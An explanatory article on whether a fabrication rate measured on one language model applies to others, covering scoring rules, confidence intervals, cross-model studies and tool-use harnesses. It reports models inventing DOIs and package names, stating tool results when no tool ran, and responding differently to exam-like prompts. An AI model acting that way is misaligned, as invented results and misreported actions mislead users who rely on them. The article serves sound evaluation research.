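# Can a fabrication rate measured on one open-weight language model be trusted for others?

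## What does a fabrication rate from one model measure?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Training pushes those probabilities toward likely continuations, which can be false. Hallucination is output that is false or unsupported by the material the model had to work with, such as a ban on pets in the summary of a lease that never mentions them. Fabrication is a narrower term for stating a specific value, source, tool or result that does not exist or that the model never obtained, such as a DOI (the permanent identifier of a published article) that no publisher ever registered. Instead of fabricating, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer or stating that the information is missing.

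Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3 8B and run it on their own machine, while a closed model such as the one behind ChatGPT stays on its owner's servers. A model family is a line of models from one developer that share an architecture and training recipe. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B belong to the same family, and Alibaba's Qwen3 belongs to a different one.

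A freshly trained model only continues text, so it may follow "Name three rivers in France" with more quiz questions. Instruction tuning, a further round of training on requests paired with good answers, teaches it to name the rivers. Many developers also train for function calling, in which the model writes a structured request such as get_weather(city="Lisbon") and ordinary software executes it. Some tests include an unconstrained condition, in which the model answers in free text with no tools to supply facts and no grammar to restrict its output. If a user asks for the current temperature in Lisbon under this condition and the model reports 19 °C "from the weather service", it has fabricated a result.

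### From a set of prompts to a percentage

In a typical single-model study, researchers pick a model and a set of prompts, such as requests for references on an eye disease. They run the prompts through a harness, which is the software around the model, including the prompt template, tool interface, parser and stopping rules. They then apply a scoring rule to each answer, count the fabrications and calculate the fabrication rate. The samples can be small. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a review of 142 articles from the first nine months of 2023, found that 64.3% of the studies in which medical professionals judged the answers used 50 or fewer queries.

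The percentage at the end depends on four things, which a short formula makes explicit:

*p*(*M*, *Q*, *H*, *S*) = the average of *S*(*H*(*M*, *q*)) over prompts *q* drawn from *Q*

Here *M* is the model, *Q* the population of prompts, *H* the harness, and *S* the scorer, which returns 1 for a fabrication and 0 otherwise. If the model picks its tokens at random, the average also includes those random draws. Changing any one of the four alone can change *p*.

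The scorer is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it includes the choice of denominator. *AI in conjunctivitis research* divides fake or inaccurate references by all references generated, so a real article with wrong details can count alongside an invented one. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* measures the share of cases with at least one hallucinated item, and a rate of that kind rises as answers get longer. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each of ten items has a 90% chance of being right, only about 35% of ten-item answers are free of error. They add that real errors cluster, so the figure offers only an intuition.

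One dataset can yield different fabrication rates depending on the denominator. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a system checked 213 prescriptions and raised 101 flags. Reviewers judged 42 of the flags to be hallucinations, each on a different prescription. The study reports a rate of 19.7%, which is the share of prescriptions with a hallucinated flag. The share of flags that were hallucinated is 41.6%.

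Scorers also differ in how they treat an honest "I don't know". Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, classifies answers to statistical questions as accurate, confidently fabricated, honestly refused, vaguely hedged or misattributed. A right-or-wrong score would count both a refusal and an invented statistic as wrong. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, built 45 of their 100 orthodontic questions around things that do not exist, so that any substantive elaboration on them would be unsupported. A test with fewer such questions would presumably give the same models a different rate. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* brought together 21 sources but did not pool their numbers, partly because their definitions of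 hallucination did not match.

### What the confidence interval covers

Studies often attach a 95% confidence interval to the rate, *p*. In its simplest form, the interval extends 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*, where *n* is the number of prompts. For the 42 hallucinations in 213 prescriptions, the interval extends about 5 percentage points each way, from roughly 14% to 25%.

Only *p* and *n* appear in that expression. The model, the harness and the scorer are constants. The interval therefore describes how far the rate might move if the researchers drew another batch of prescriptions from the same source and ran them through the same system. Four times as many prompts would halve its width, and no number of prompts would bring in any information about a second model. With respect to models the sample size is one, and one observation gives no estimate of spread. (A prediction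 interval, the range expected for a new and untested model, needs several.)

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a related mistake in psychology, where researchers give language models questionnaires written for humans. A study may collect 1,000 completions from one model and analyze them as if they came from 1,000 participants. The completions can be independent draws from that model's output distribution, but they share one set of weights and one training history, so a confidence interval that treats them as separate participants is far too narrow.

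### Three claims that one number may have to carry

The most modest claim is that this model fabricates at rate *p* in this set-up. A single-model study can establish that if the scoring is sound and the report lists all four ingredients. The confidence interval applies to this claim.

A second kind of claim is that an intervention raises or lowers the rate. The prescription study tested one by adding drug knowledge to the system and running the same 213 prescriptions again. The rate fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. In a pairwise comparison, 33 prescriptions had a hallucination only without the added knowledge, and one had a hallucination only with it. This leaves little doubt that the added knowledge lowered the rate for that system. Such a comparison can also remain valid despite some scoring errors, because a reviewer who is too strict in both conditions inflates both rates but may not change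 which is higher. That another model would respond in the same way is a further assumption, which the paired design doesn't test.

The third claim is that language models in general fabricate at rate *p*. Supporting this claim requires a sample from a population of models. Lin warns that findings in GPT-4 do not automatically extend to LLaMA or Claude, since differences in architecture and training can make them functionally distinct systems. *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion* found hallucination rates from 21.1% to 49.5% across models on one task, writing database queries from clinical-trial criteria.

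*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) classifies research goals by the kind of model they require, and any model is sufficient for an existence proof. A single model that invents DOIs therefore refutes the claim that language models never invent them, but it doesn't show how often other models do.

### The case for a single open-weight model

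The main reason to still work this way is that downloaded weights don't change. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a provider can alter a closed model without notice or withdraw it. They cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. They also note that the product may wrap the model in hidden prompts, filters and search tools, whose effects an outsider cannot separate from the model's own.

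Published LLM results can fail badly when rerun. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, 18 of the 69 appeared to come with complete code and data, and five of the 18 ran. The team partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none. One of the studies that failed had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but fifteen reruns gave a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%.

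Open weights would have fixed only some of these problems. The most common obstacles were missing or inadequate materials, with 35 of the 85 articles supplying no code or data and another 15 supplying too little to use. Angermeir and colleagues considered withdrawn models the only obstacle specific to commercial systems. In the GPT-4 case, the original article did not specify the version used, so the team had to guess, and that guess may account for some of the gap. They also did not rerun a comparison group of open-weight studies. Their result is strong evidence that this literature reproduces poorly, but weaker evidence about how much switching to open weights would help.

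Relying on fixed weights also requires someone to keep and run a copy. Ten of the fifteen models named in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had stopped answering queries by August 17, 2026. One of the retired models was Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights, which the authors had used through a hosting service. Hung chose four open-weight models to aid replication but accessed them over the internet, and a few early queries to one of them went to a host that ran it at reduced numerical precision. Hung reached another of the four through an address ending in "latest", which can later point to a newer model.

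The remaining attraction of a small open-weight model is its low cost. Angermeir and colleagues capped their spending at $500 per study and note that a single run of one experiment in their sample could cost up to $600. A researcher can run a small open-weight model on one good graphics card as often as they like.

### Two studies that state their own limit

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a single graphics card with no tools or retrieval. They varied only the depth of reasoning and whether the prompts used exam-like or everyday phrasing. They fixed the random seed so that repeated runs matched bit for bit, but this does not show how much the results would differ with another seed.

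One of the study's six scenarios asked for citations. The exam-like prompt demanded exactly three DOIs with no hedging, and the model complied on 35% of 20 items at medium reasoning depth and 25% at high. The everyday prompt allowed the model to admit uncertainty, and in nearly 75% of answers it did so and gave no DOI. The study uses Wilson confidence intervals, which behave better in small samples than the standard kind; for 7 successes out of 20, the interval runs from about 18% to 57%. A larger problem with reading these figures as fabrication rates is that the scorer looked for strings in the form of a DOI and never checked whether the DOI existed, so three invented DOIs in the right format would count as full compliance. The study lists a DOI lookup among its future improvements.

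Their argument for using one model is good for the second kind of claim. If changing a prompt's wording moves a score as much as changing the weights does, ranking models under a single wording may mislead, and the clean way to find out is to keep the model fixed and vary the wording. They acknowledge that a single text-only model "limits claims about generality" and ask for replication across architectures, sizes, training regimes and function calling. They nonetheless conclude that cues can reshape "LLM outputs". The word "can" makes this defensible as an existence proof, but a hurried reader will probably take it as a broader claim.

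The study by Freeman and colleagues, engineers at the equipment maker Trane Technologies, has the same limit and some others. They tested five prompting methods meant to reduce hallucination, all on GPT-5-chat, a closed model. For each method, they ran one fixed prompt 100 times, and GPT-5-chat also judged whether each new answer was better than, equal to or worse than a baseline answer. The method that added a structured description of the equipment to the prompt won all 100 comparisons.

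A Wilson interval around 100 out of 100 would run from about 96% to 100%, but it would cover only the randomness of the model's sampling on a single question about a faulty air conditioner, because the prompt never varied. GPT-5-chat was both the model and the scorer, so swapping in another model would change two of the four ingredients at once. Any bias it has toward its own style or longer answers would also count in the method's favor. A human reviewer checked 20 of the winning trials and agreed that the answers were more useful, but found the judge somewhat lenient about wordiness. The verdicts only compare answers, so they don't give a fabrication rate. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge the single model, the shared judge and the repeated prompt, and offer their results as "directional signals in our deployment context", which is about as much as the design can support.

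### How common single-model studies are

Some reviews in neighboring fields count how many studies compared models, but none of these counts isolates studies of fabrication. Of the 85 software-engineering articles, 43 compared several models. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers 60 studies, all of which tested ChatGPT. Five also tested Bard, one Perplexity and one Bing, so at least 53 tested only ChatGPT. Comparisons were more common in research on patient leaflets, where *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* found 25 studies that compared models and only five that tested a single one. Reviews themselves can be limited to one product. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* found 15 systematic reviews devoted to ChatGPT alone and 15 that considered more than one model. These counts can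 also overstate the variety of models tested, since two versions of ChatGPT count as two models but come from one developer.

Testing one model is fine if the conclusions are limited to that model. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that more than a fifth committed what it calls the surrogate fallacy, extending results from the models they tested to others they did not. More than a fifth, not necessarily the same papers, did not specify the exact model version, and without it readers cannot tell exactly which model even a claim about one model in one set-up refers to.

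## How far apart are model families on the same test?

To measure how much the model itself matters, a researcher has to keep the prompts, harness and scorer fixed and change only the model. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, did this with 35 open-weight models from six developers. Roig's software fills a database with made-up entities and facts, then uses templates to turn them into documents. Roig therefore knows the right answer to every question in advance, so a program can score the models' answers.

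Some of the questions are traps about an entity that appears in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the renewal date of a contract that has none. The right response is to say that the documents don't contain the answer. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong, so it doesn't cover errors on ordinary questions. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is). The rates below are each model's lowest at any temperature and on any hardware, so a model's rate in other settings may be higher.

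With about 32,000 tokens of documents (very roughly 24,000 English words), GLM 4.5 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI fabricated on 1.19% of the trap questions. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated on 39.98%, Llama 3.1 70B on 49.50%, and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny on 78.27%. The median rate across the 35 models was 25.79%, and only seven models stayed below 10%. Noise can't explain gaps this large, since the rates for one Qwen3 model differed by only 2.38 percentage points (24.01% and 21.63%) when Roig ran it on two servers of the same type.

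GLM 4.5 invented an answer to about one trap question in 84, while Granite 4.0 H Tiny did so almost four times in five. Someone who had tested only GLM 4.5 might have called fabrication by language models a nearly solved problem.

Two models can be about equally good at finding facts and still fabricate at very different rates. When the documents contained the answer, GLM 4.5 Air was correct 91.47% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 90.18%. On the trap questions, which the documents couldn't answer, GLM fabricated 3.37% of the time and Llama 49.50%. A benchmark with only answerable questions would give them similar scores.

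### Developer, size and release

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. The three Llama 3.1 models illustrate this most clearly, with rates of 39.98% at 8 billion parameters, 49.50% at 70 billion and 26.51% at 405 billion. Roig gives no statistic for the claim, but the 35 rates and the models' published sizes allow a rough check. After the usual adjustment for the number of categories, the developer accounts for about 58% of the variance in the rates, and total parameter count (on a logarithmic scale) for about 40%. So the claim holds, though size matters too. Developer and size also overlap, because all the GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models in the study have more than 100 billion parameters.

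Rates also vary widely within a family. The 16 Qwen models range from 7.04% to 57.44%, which is most of the study's full range. Qwen3 4B had the highest rate of the 16, while a later release of the same size had a rate of 25.30%. DeepSeek V3 fabricated on 26.49% of traps and its successor V3.1 on 6.35%. Roig suspects that developers of the low-fabrication models trained specifically against fabrication, which fits these drops between releases, but the study didn't examine anyone's training. In practice, a rate applies to a particular release, and knowing only that a tested model was a Qwen gives little indication of its rate.

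### When the order of models changes

Roig repeated the test with more documents, up to 128,000 tokens for 26 of the models and 200,000 for 11. This table gives the lowest fabrication rate on trap questions, in percent, for seven of the models Roig tested.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
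| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| Qwen3 4B (later release) | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not tested |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B have the same fabrication rate at a context length of 32K tokens, but at 200K GLM 4.6's rate is 59 percentage points higher. GLM 4.6 has the highest rate of the 11 models at 200K, and Qwen3 4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, has the second-lowest.

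Rank correlation measures how well an order is preserved, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. Between 32K and 128K it is about 0.90 across the 26 models, so a ranking made on short documents would still be a good guide at 128K. Between 32K and 200K it drops to about 0.33 across the 11 models. Most of that drop comes from GLM 4.6 alone, and without it the correlation is about 0.71. The ranking therefore holds up reasonably well for the typical model, but not for GLM 4.6.

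Testing a single model could also give the wrong direction for the effect of longer inputs. Llama 3.1 8B's fabrication rate fell from 39.98% to 32.15% with more documents, so researchers who tested only that model might recommend longer inputs. The fall probably isn't a real improvement, because the model's overall accuracy also dropped, from 54.11% to 44.15%. A model that handles long texts poorly may simply give fewer answers.

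Temperature mattered much less. At temperature 0 a model always picks the likeliest token, and people often choose that setting hoping for fewer errors. Roig compared temperature 0 with three higher temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. One of the higher temperatures had the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of them, and Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

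However, this comparison sets three higher temperatures against temperature 0. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest fabrication rate about 75% of the time, but this happened only 53% of the time. If anything, the counts favor temperature 0. The effect is small either way. Choosing the setting with the least fabrication instead of the one with the best overall accuracy lowered Llama 3.1 70B's fabrication rate from 53.04% to 49.50%, one of the larger changes in the study.

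Temperature 0 can also make a model's reply run on endlessly, and some models are more prone to this than others. With 128K tokens of documents, this happened to Llama 3.1 8B 14.05% of the time at temperature 0 and 2.05% at temperature 1. At 32K, most models had almost no such failures at any setting. One model also fabricated about twice as often on one brand of hardware as on another, probably because the two ran different versions of the serving software, which is part of the harness.

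### Invented references, and whether open weights matter

All of Roig's models have downloadable weights, so the results don't show whether closed models behave differently. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared five open-weight and five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral. Each model received the same requests for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser's software looked up the 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases and scored each from 0 to 100 for how well it matched a real record. The title made up 60% of the score, and the authors and year 20% each. Naser counted any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated.

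Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so a librarian who had tried only one of them could mislead students who use the other. The number of failed citations per request varies even more, because some models offer more references than others. For the same prompts, GPT-5-mini produced 406 citations that failed the check, and Llama 4 Scout produced 4,421.

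Some of this spread comes from the cutoff. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them to be real. With a cutoff of 65, the rates range only from 9.3% to 23.8%. GPT-5-mini is still the best, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 replaces Haiku 4.5 as the worst, and GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth. The looser cutoff comes closer to measuring fabrication in the narrow sense, since an article cited with a garbled title does exist. A factor of about two and a half between best and worst is therefore a fairer summary than the factor of five that Naser reports.

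Open and closed models had almost the same fabrication rates at the stricter cutoff, 41.3% and 42.3%. Those figures pool all the citations in each group, so the two GPT-5 models, which gave few citations and mostly good ones, have little effect on the closed rate. Weighting the five models in each group equally gives 41.5% for open and 37.1% for closed. Both gaps are small compared with the 45 points between the best and worst closed models. This comparison can't show that openness never matters, because it covers only five models of each kind, and they were chosen for other reasons. But it suggests that researchers who pick an open-weight model so that others can rerun the study aren't thereby picking one that is unusually bad or good at citing.

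Newer models weren't reliably better. The rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5. In both pairs from the same generation, the larger model had the lower rate. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 33.5%, compared with 49.4% for Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5-mini's was half that of GPT-5-nano. All four differences keep their direction at the looser cutoff.

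Three models appear in both tests. From lowest fabrication rate to highest, they are DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, both on Naser's citations (28.9%, 33.5% and 49.4%) and on Roig's short-document traps (6.35%, 28.08% and 44.44%). The matching order is encouraging but weak evidence, since three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The gaps between the models also differ across the tests. DeepSeek V3.1's rate is 21.7 percentage points below Maverick's on Roig's test but only 4.6 points below it on Naser's.

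### Tests on which even the best model does badly

When no model does well, the practical lesson depends less on which model was tested. Hung asked four open-weight models for statistics on AI governance, such as how many AI patents a country's applicants published in a given year. The test covered 2,990 facts, each asked in three wordings, for a total of 35,880 queries across the four models.

Hung uses five outcome codes. Verified accuracy requires a number within 10% of the reference value, and a number further off counts as confident fabrication. The other three codes cover refusals, hedges that give no number, and replies about the wrong country, year or indicator.

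Mistral Large 3 fabricated in 61.2% of its replies, DeepSeek-V3 in 67.3%, Qwen3-235B in 73.5% and Llama 4 Maverick in 85.1%. A reader who saw only one of these results would rightly not trust the models for statistics, but would misjudge how often the others fabricate. The gap of 24 points between the highest and lowest rates is also larger than the roughly 9 points that question wording accounted for.

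These fabrication rates are close to plain error rates. Honest refusals made up less than 0.1% of replies, even though the basic prompt asked for a number only if the model had the information, so nearly every inaccurate reply was coded as a "fabrication". An estimate of 12,000 publications for a true value of 15,000 is coded the same way as an invented number. The rates also depend on the mix of topics. On computing power and model size, the four models were accurate only 1.8% of the time on average, and Llama 4 Maverick got none of 342 such replies right. On regulation, which included the easy question of whether a country had published an AI strategy, the four models averaged 42.2%.

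Hung had earlier run a similar audit on Llama-3 8B alone, with 1,704 prompts about 213 countries. Reviewers objected to the lack of a comparison model, among other things, and the four-model study was partly a response. Hung says smaller models are more likely to refuse such questions. If so, the earlier design could have misled readers about both how larger models fail and how often they do.

Roig tested versions of three of Hung's four models. Llama 4 Maverick was the worst of the three in both studies, but Qwen3-235B did better than DeepSeek V3 on Roig's short-document traps and worse on Hung's statistics.

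Software packages are another weak spot for nearly every model. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests. Some were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package that doesn't exist. If a model writes code that uses the invented name, an attacker can register that name and wait for developers to install it. The test also included 91 solvable requests, most of them small edits of the impossible ones, to catch models that refuse too readily. A Claude model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a 138-reply sample.

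MiniMax-M3 hallucinated on 23% of the impossible requests and CodeLlama 7B on 90%. Testing only one of them would give a misleading picture of how often coding models recognize an impossible task. A general tendency to refuse explains little of the difference, because the 17 models together wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

Larger models hallucinated less, but how much less depended on the kind of request. The hallucination rates are percentages from Dasu and colleagues. The first column covers models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the last covers those of 80 billion or more.

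| Kind of request | Up to 7B | 14B to 32B | 80B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical impossibilities | 84 | 49 | 32 |
| Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | 88 | 71 | 61 |
| Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100 | 90 | 85 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, used the invented name in all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models show the effect of size more clearly because they differ mainly in size. The 20-billion and 120-billion versions both hallucinated on 46% of requests overall. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theory (26% against 30%) but about as often on plausible names (80% against 79%). Dasu and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size helps it learn what is impossible but not which names exist. That seems plausible, because many texts discuss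 famous theorems but none list the packages that nobody has written.

The comparison by size has a confound. The 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters ran with weights compressed to 4 bits and the five larger ones ran at full precision, so compression may explain part of the improvement with size. Training also matters at a fixed size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% of requests and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 37%, although DeepSeek built its model by further training a Qwen model of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill could therefore be counted in either family, and two models descended from one family can have very different rates.

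MiniMax-M3 was the exception on package names, with a fabrication rate of 50% for JavaScript and Rust. Testing it alone would have suggested a rate about half that of most other models. It also ran out of its output allowance while still reasoning on 28 of the 361 prompts, eight of them solvable, so in some cases it avoided fabricating but gave no answer. A study of any one of the other 16 models would have been about right on this narrow point. The request explained 34% of the variance in outcomes and the model's identity only 15%, largely because some requests led nearly all the models to fabricate.

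### Leaderboards in late 2026

Most of the models in these comparisons have newer successors, so public leaderboards are the better source for current ones. Because many tests reward guessing, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall whose main score penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. Their company, Artificial Analysis, evaluates models from all the major developers and keeps the results up to date.

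Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. The rate therefore describes how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

In December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. Rounding in the published scores could move that rate by about six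 points either way.

Testing only Gemini 4 Carbon would suggest that current models nearly always admit it when they don't know an answer, while testing only Claude Fable 5.2 would suggest that they guess more often than not. The second conclusion is accurate but easy to misread, because Fable 5.2 answers only about one in eight of all the questions wrongly.

The leaders also change quickly. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. Later, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. About a year after launch, a Claude model led on accuracy and two Gemini models had the lowest hallucination rates. A developer's reputation for honest models can therefore be out of date within a year.

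Vectara runs a leaderboard for a different task, in which models summarize articles that the company keeps private. A detection model scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Because the articles supply the facts, a low hallucination rate reflects faithfulness to a text rather than knowledge or willingness to abstain, so the percentages on the two leaderboards aren't comparable.

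In October 2026 Artificial Analysis also checked whether its choice of questions mattered by comparing 86 models' net scores on public questions with their scores on private questions from the same source. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

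## How much of the rate comes from the test set-up?

Sometimes most of the rate comes from the test set-up. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models as agents, which worked through tasks by calling simulated tools such as a weather service, a calendar and a store of patient records. Gurram counted how often a model reported a tool's result in a trial where no tool had run. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a further-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

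All 13 models ran in the same harness, but a large part of the spread in their fabrication rates depends on one rule in the harness's parser, the code that reads each reply and decides what to do next.

### An answer written before the tool runs

The harness used a text format called ReAct. The model writes a line beginning "Action:" that names a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. When the model has enough information to answer, it writes a line beginning "Final Answer:".

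Suppose a user asks for the weather in Mumbai. The model should write the action and then stop, but the format doesn't force it to. A harness can do that with a stop sequence, a string that halts generation as soon as it appears, but Gurram's harness had none. The model could therefore write the action and go straight on to "Final Answer: It is 31 °C in Mumbai". The parser gave priority to the final answer, so it ended the episode without running the weather tool, and the 31 °C was a guess.

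The nine models that Gurram classes as proprietary produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of these, the model had written an action and a final answer together. Gurram kept no step-by-step logs for the four open-weight models, so it is only an inference that the same pattern explains Hermes's rate, which was the highest.

The interface can make a large difference to the fabrication rate. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, where the model writes calls in its own built-in format and the server extracts them. Only a run without a tool call can count as a fabrication here, so on the same tasks the native interface would have capped the model's fabrication rate at 6.5%, compared with the 17% that Gurram measured.

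The rate is the product of two numbers:

fabrication rate = (share of runs with no tool call) × (share of those runs in which the model states a result anyway)

The table splits seven models' rates this way, in percent. The first three columns of figures use a GPT-4.1-mini judge, and the last uses Gurram's rule-based classifier, which misses about a third of the cases the judge flags. The headline figures above come from the classifier and are lower bounds.

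| Model | No tool call | Stated a result anyway | Rate (judge) | Rate (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 95 | 69 | 65.5 | 38.5 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 77 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39 | 67 | 26.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 24 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15 | 93 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 | 27 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By the judge's count, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have almost the same fabrication rate, for opposite reasons. GPT-4o-mini often skipped the tool but usually didn't claim a result, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely skipped it but nearly always invented a result when it did. A better parser would mainly reduce the number of skipped calls. It would probably do little about GPT-4.1-mini's tendency to invent missing results, which it could still do whenever a call fails to run for some other reason.

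The fabrication rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with size across the three Qwen2.5 models. It was 6.5% at 3 billion parameters, 0% at 7 billion and 17% at 14 billion. The 14B model ran in a compressed form, so size isn't the only difference between the models.

Two other features of the test matter less than they might seem to. Gurram had the harness corrupt one argument of the first tool call in each run, to study how errors spread, but this can't affect a run with no call. The simulated tools don't seem to cause the fabrication either. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks both ways, and fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

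### Interfaces, templates and parsers

Other studies also find that text-based tool loops are fragile. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) varied the wording of prompts about molecules. In a plain-text loop, the gap between the highest and lowest tool-call rates was 0.43 for Qwen3 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 24B and 0.22 for Llama 8B. Under the native interface, the gap was zero for all three. On tasks involving tables, the native interface removed less of the effect of wording.

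Asking a model to reason before acting can also stop it from calling tools. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), this instruction cut accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models described the call they would make but never produced a valid one. Gurram's harness would count such a run as a fabrication if the model then stated a result.

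Smaller formatting choices, such as the chat template, have smaller effects. A chat template converts a conversation into the single stream of text that the model reads. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared each model's own template with pasting the whole history into one user message. Three Qwen models scored about 6–8% better with their own templates on a standard test of multi-turn tool calling.

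A parser can record errors that the model never made. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) allowed Qwen 3 4B only 200 tokens per reply, and 352 of its 500 replies hit that limit while the model was still reasoning. The parser then picked the first listed tool that the reasoning mentioned and recorded it as the model's choice. All 61 errors in the original result for that model came from these unfinished replies.

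### The same answers under different scorers

Gurram also scored one set of Gemini-2.0-Flash runs in several ways. The model was right 63.4% of the time by word matching and 5.6% of the time by a check against the tools' true outputs. The benchmark's stored reference answers were only descriptions of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An answer could pass word matching by repeating one of the description's main words, so an invented temperature for Mumbai counted as correct.

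The stricter check relies on the simulated tools always returning the same output for the same input, so Gurram could recompute what each tool should have returned and compare it with the calls and the values in the answer. The stricter check and word matching ranked seven models in almost unrelated orders. OpenAI's o3-mini came first under the stricter check and second from last under word matching.

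Human reviewers didn't solve the problem. Three people labeled 100 runs and agreed closely with one another, but they saw the same task descriptions. They disagreed with the strict check on 18 runs, and the true outputs supported the check in 16 of these and the reviewers in none. In eight of the 18, the model described a plausible result without running any tool, which is the failure a fabrication study needs to catch.

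A poor scorer can also distort a comparison between two conditions. Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the first tool call had one wrong argument, such as Manchester instead of London. The wrong argument raised the measured error rate by 22.0 percentage points under the strict check and by 2.5 points under a panel of three language-model judges, but lowered it by 3.2 points under word matching. Word matching's errors didn't cancel out between the two conditions because it couldn't detect the mistake Gurram had introduced.

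The measured hallucination rate can depend on which model judges the answers, even when the answers are the same. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five models judged 200 answers each from Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, both acting as dental hygiene coaches. The larger Granite-4.2-30B flagged 3.5% of Granite-4.1-8B's answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 21.5%. All five judges flagged Qwen more often than Granite, but the gap was clear only with GPT-6.1 Sol, at 17.5 points. With the other four, it was 1.0 to 3.5 points, small enough to be chance.

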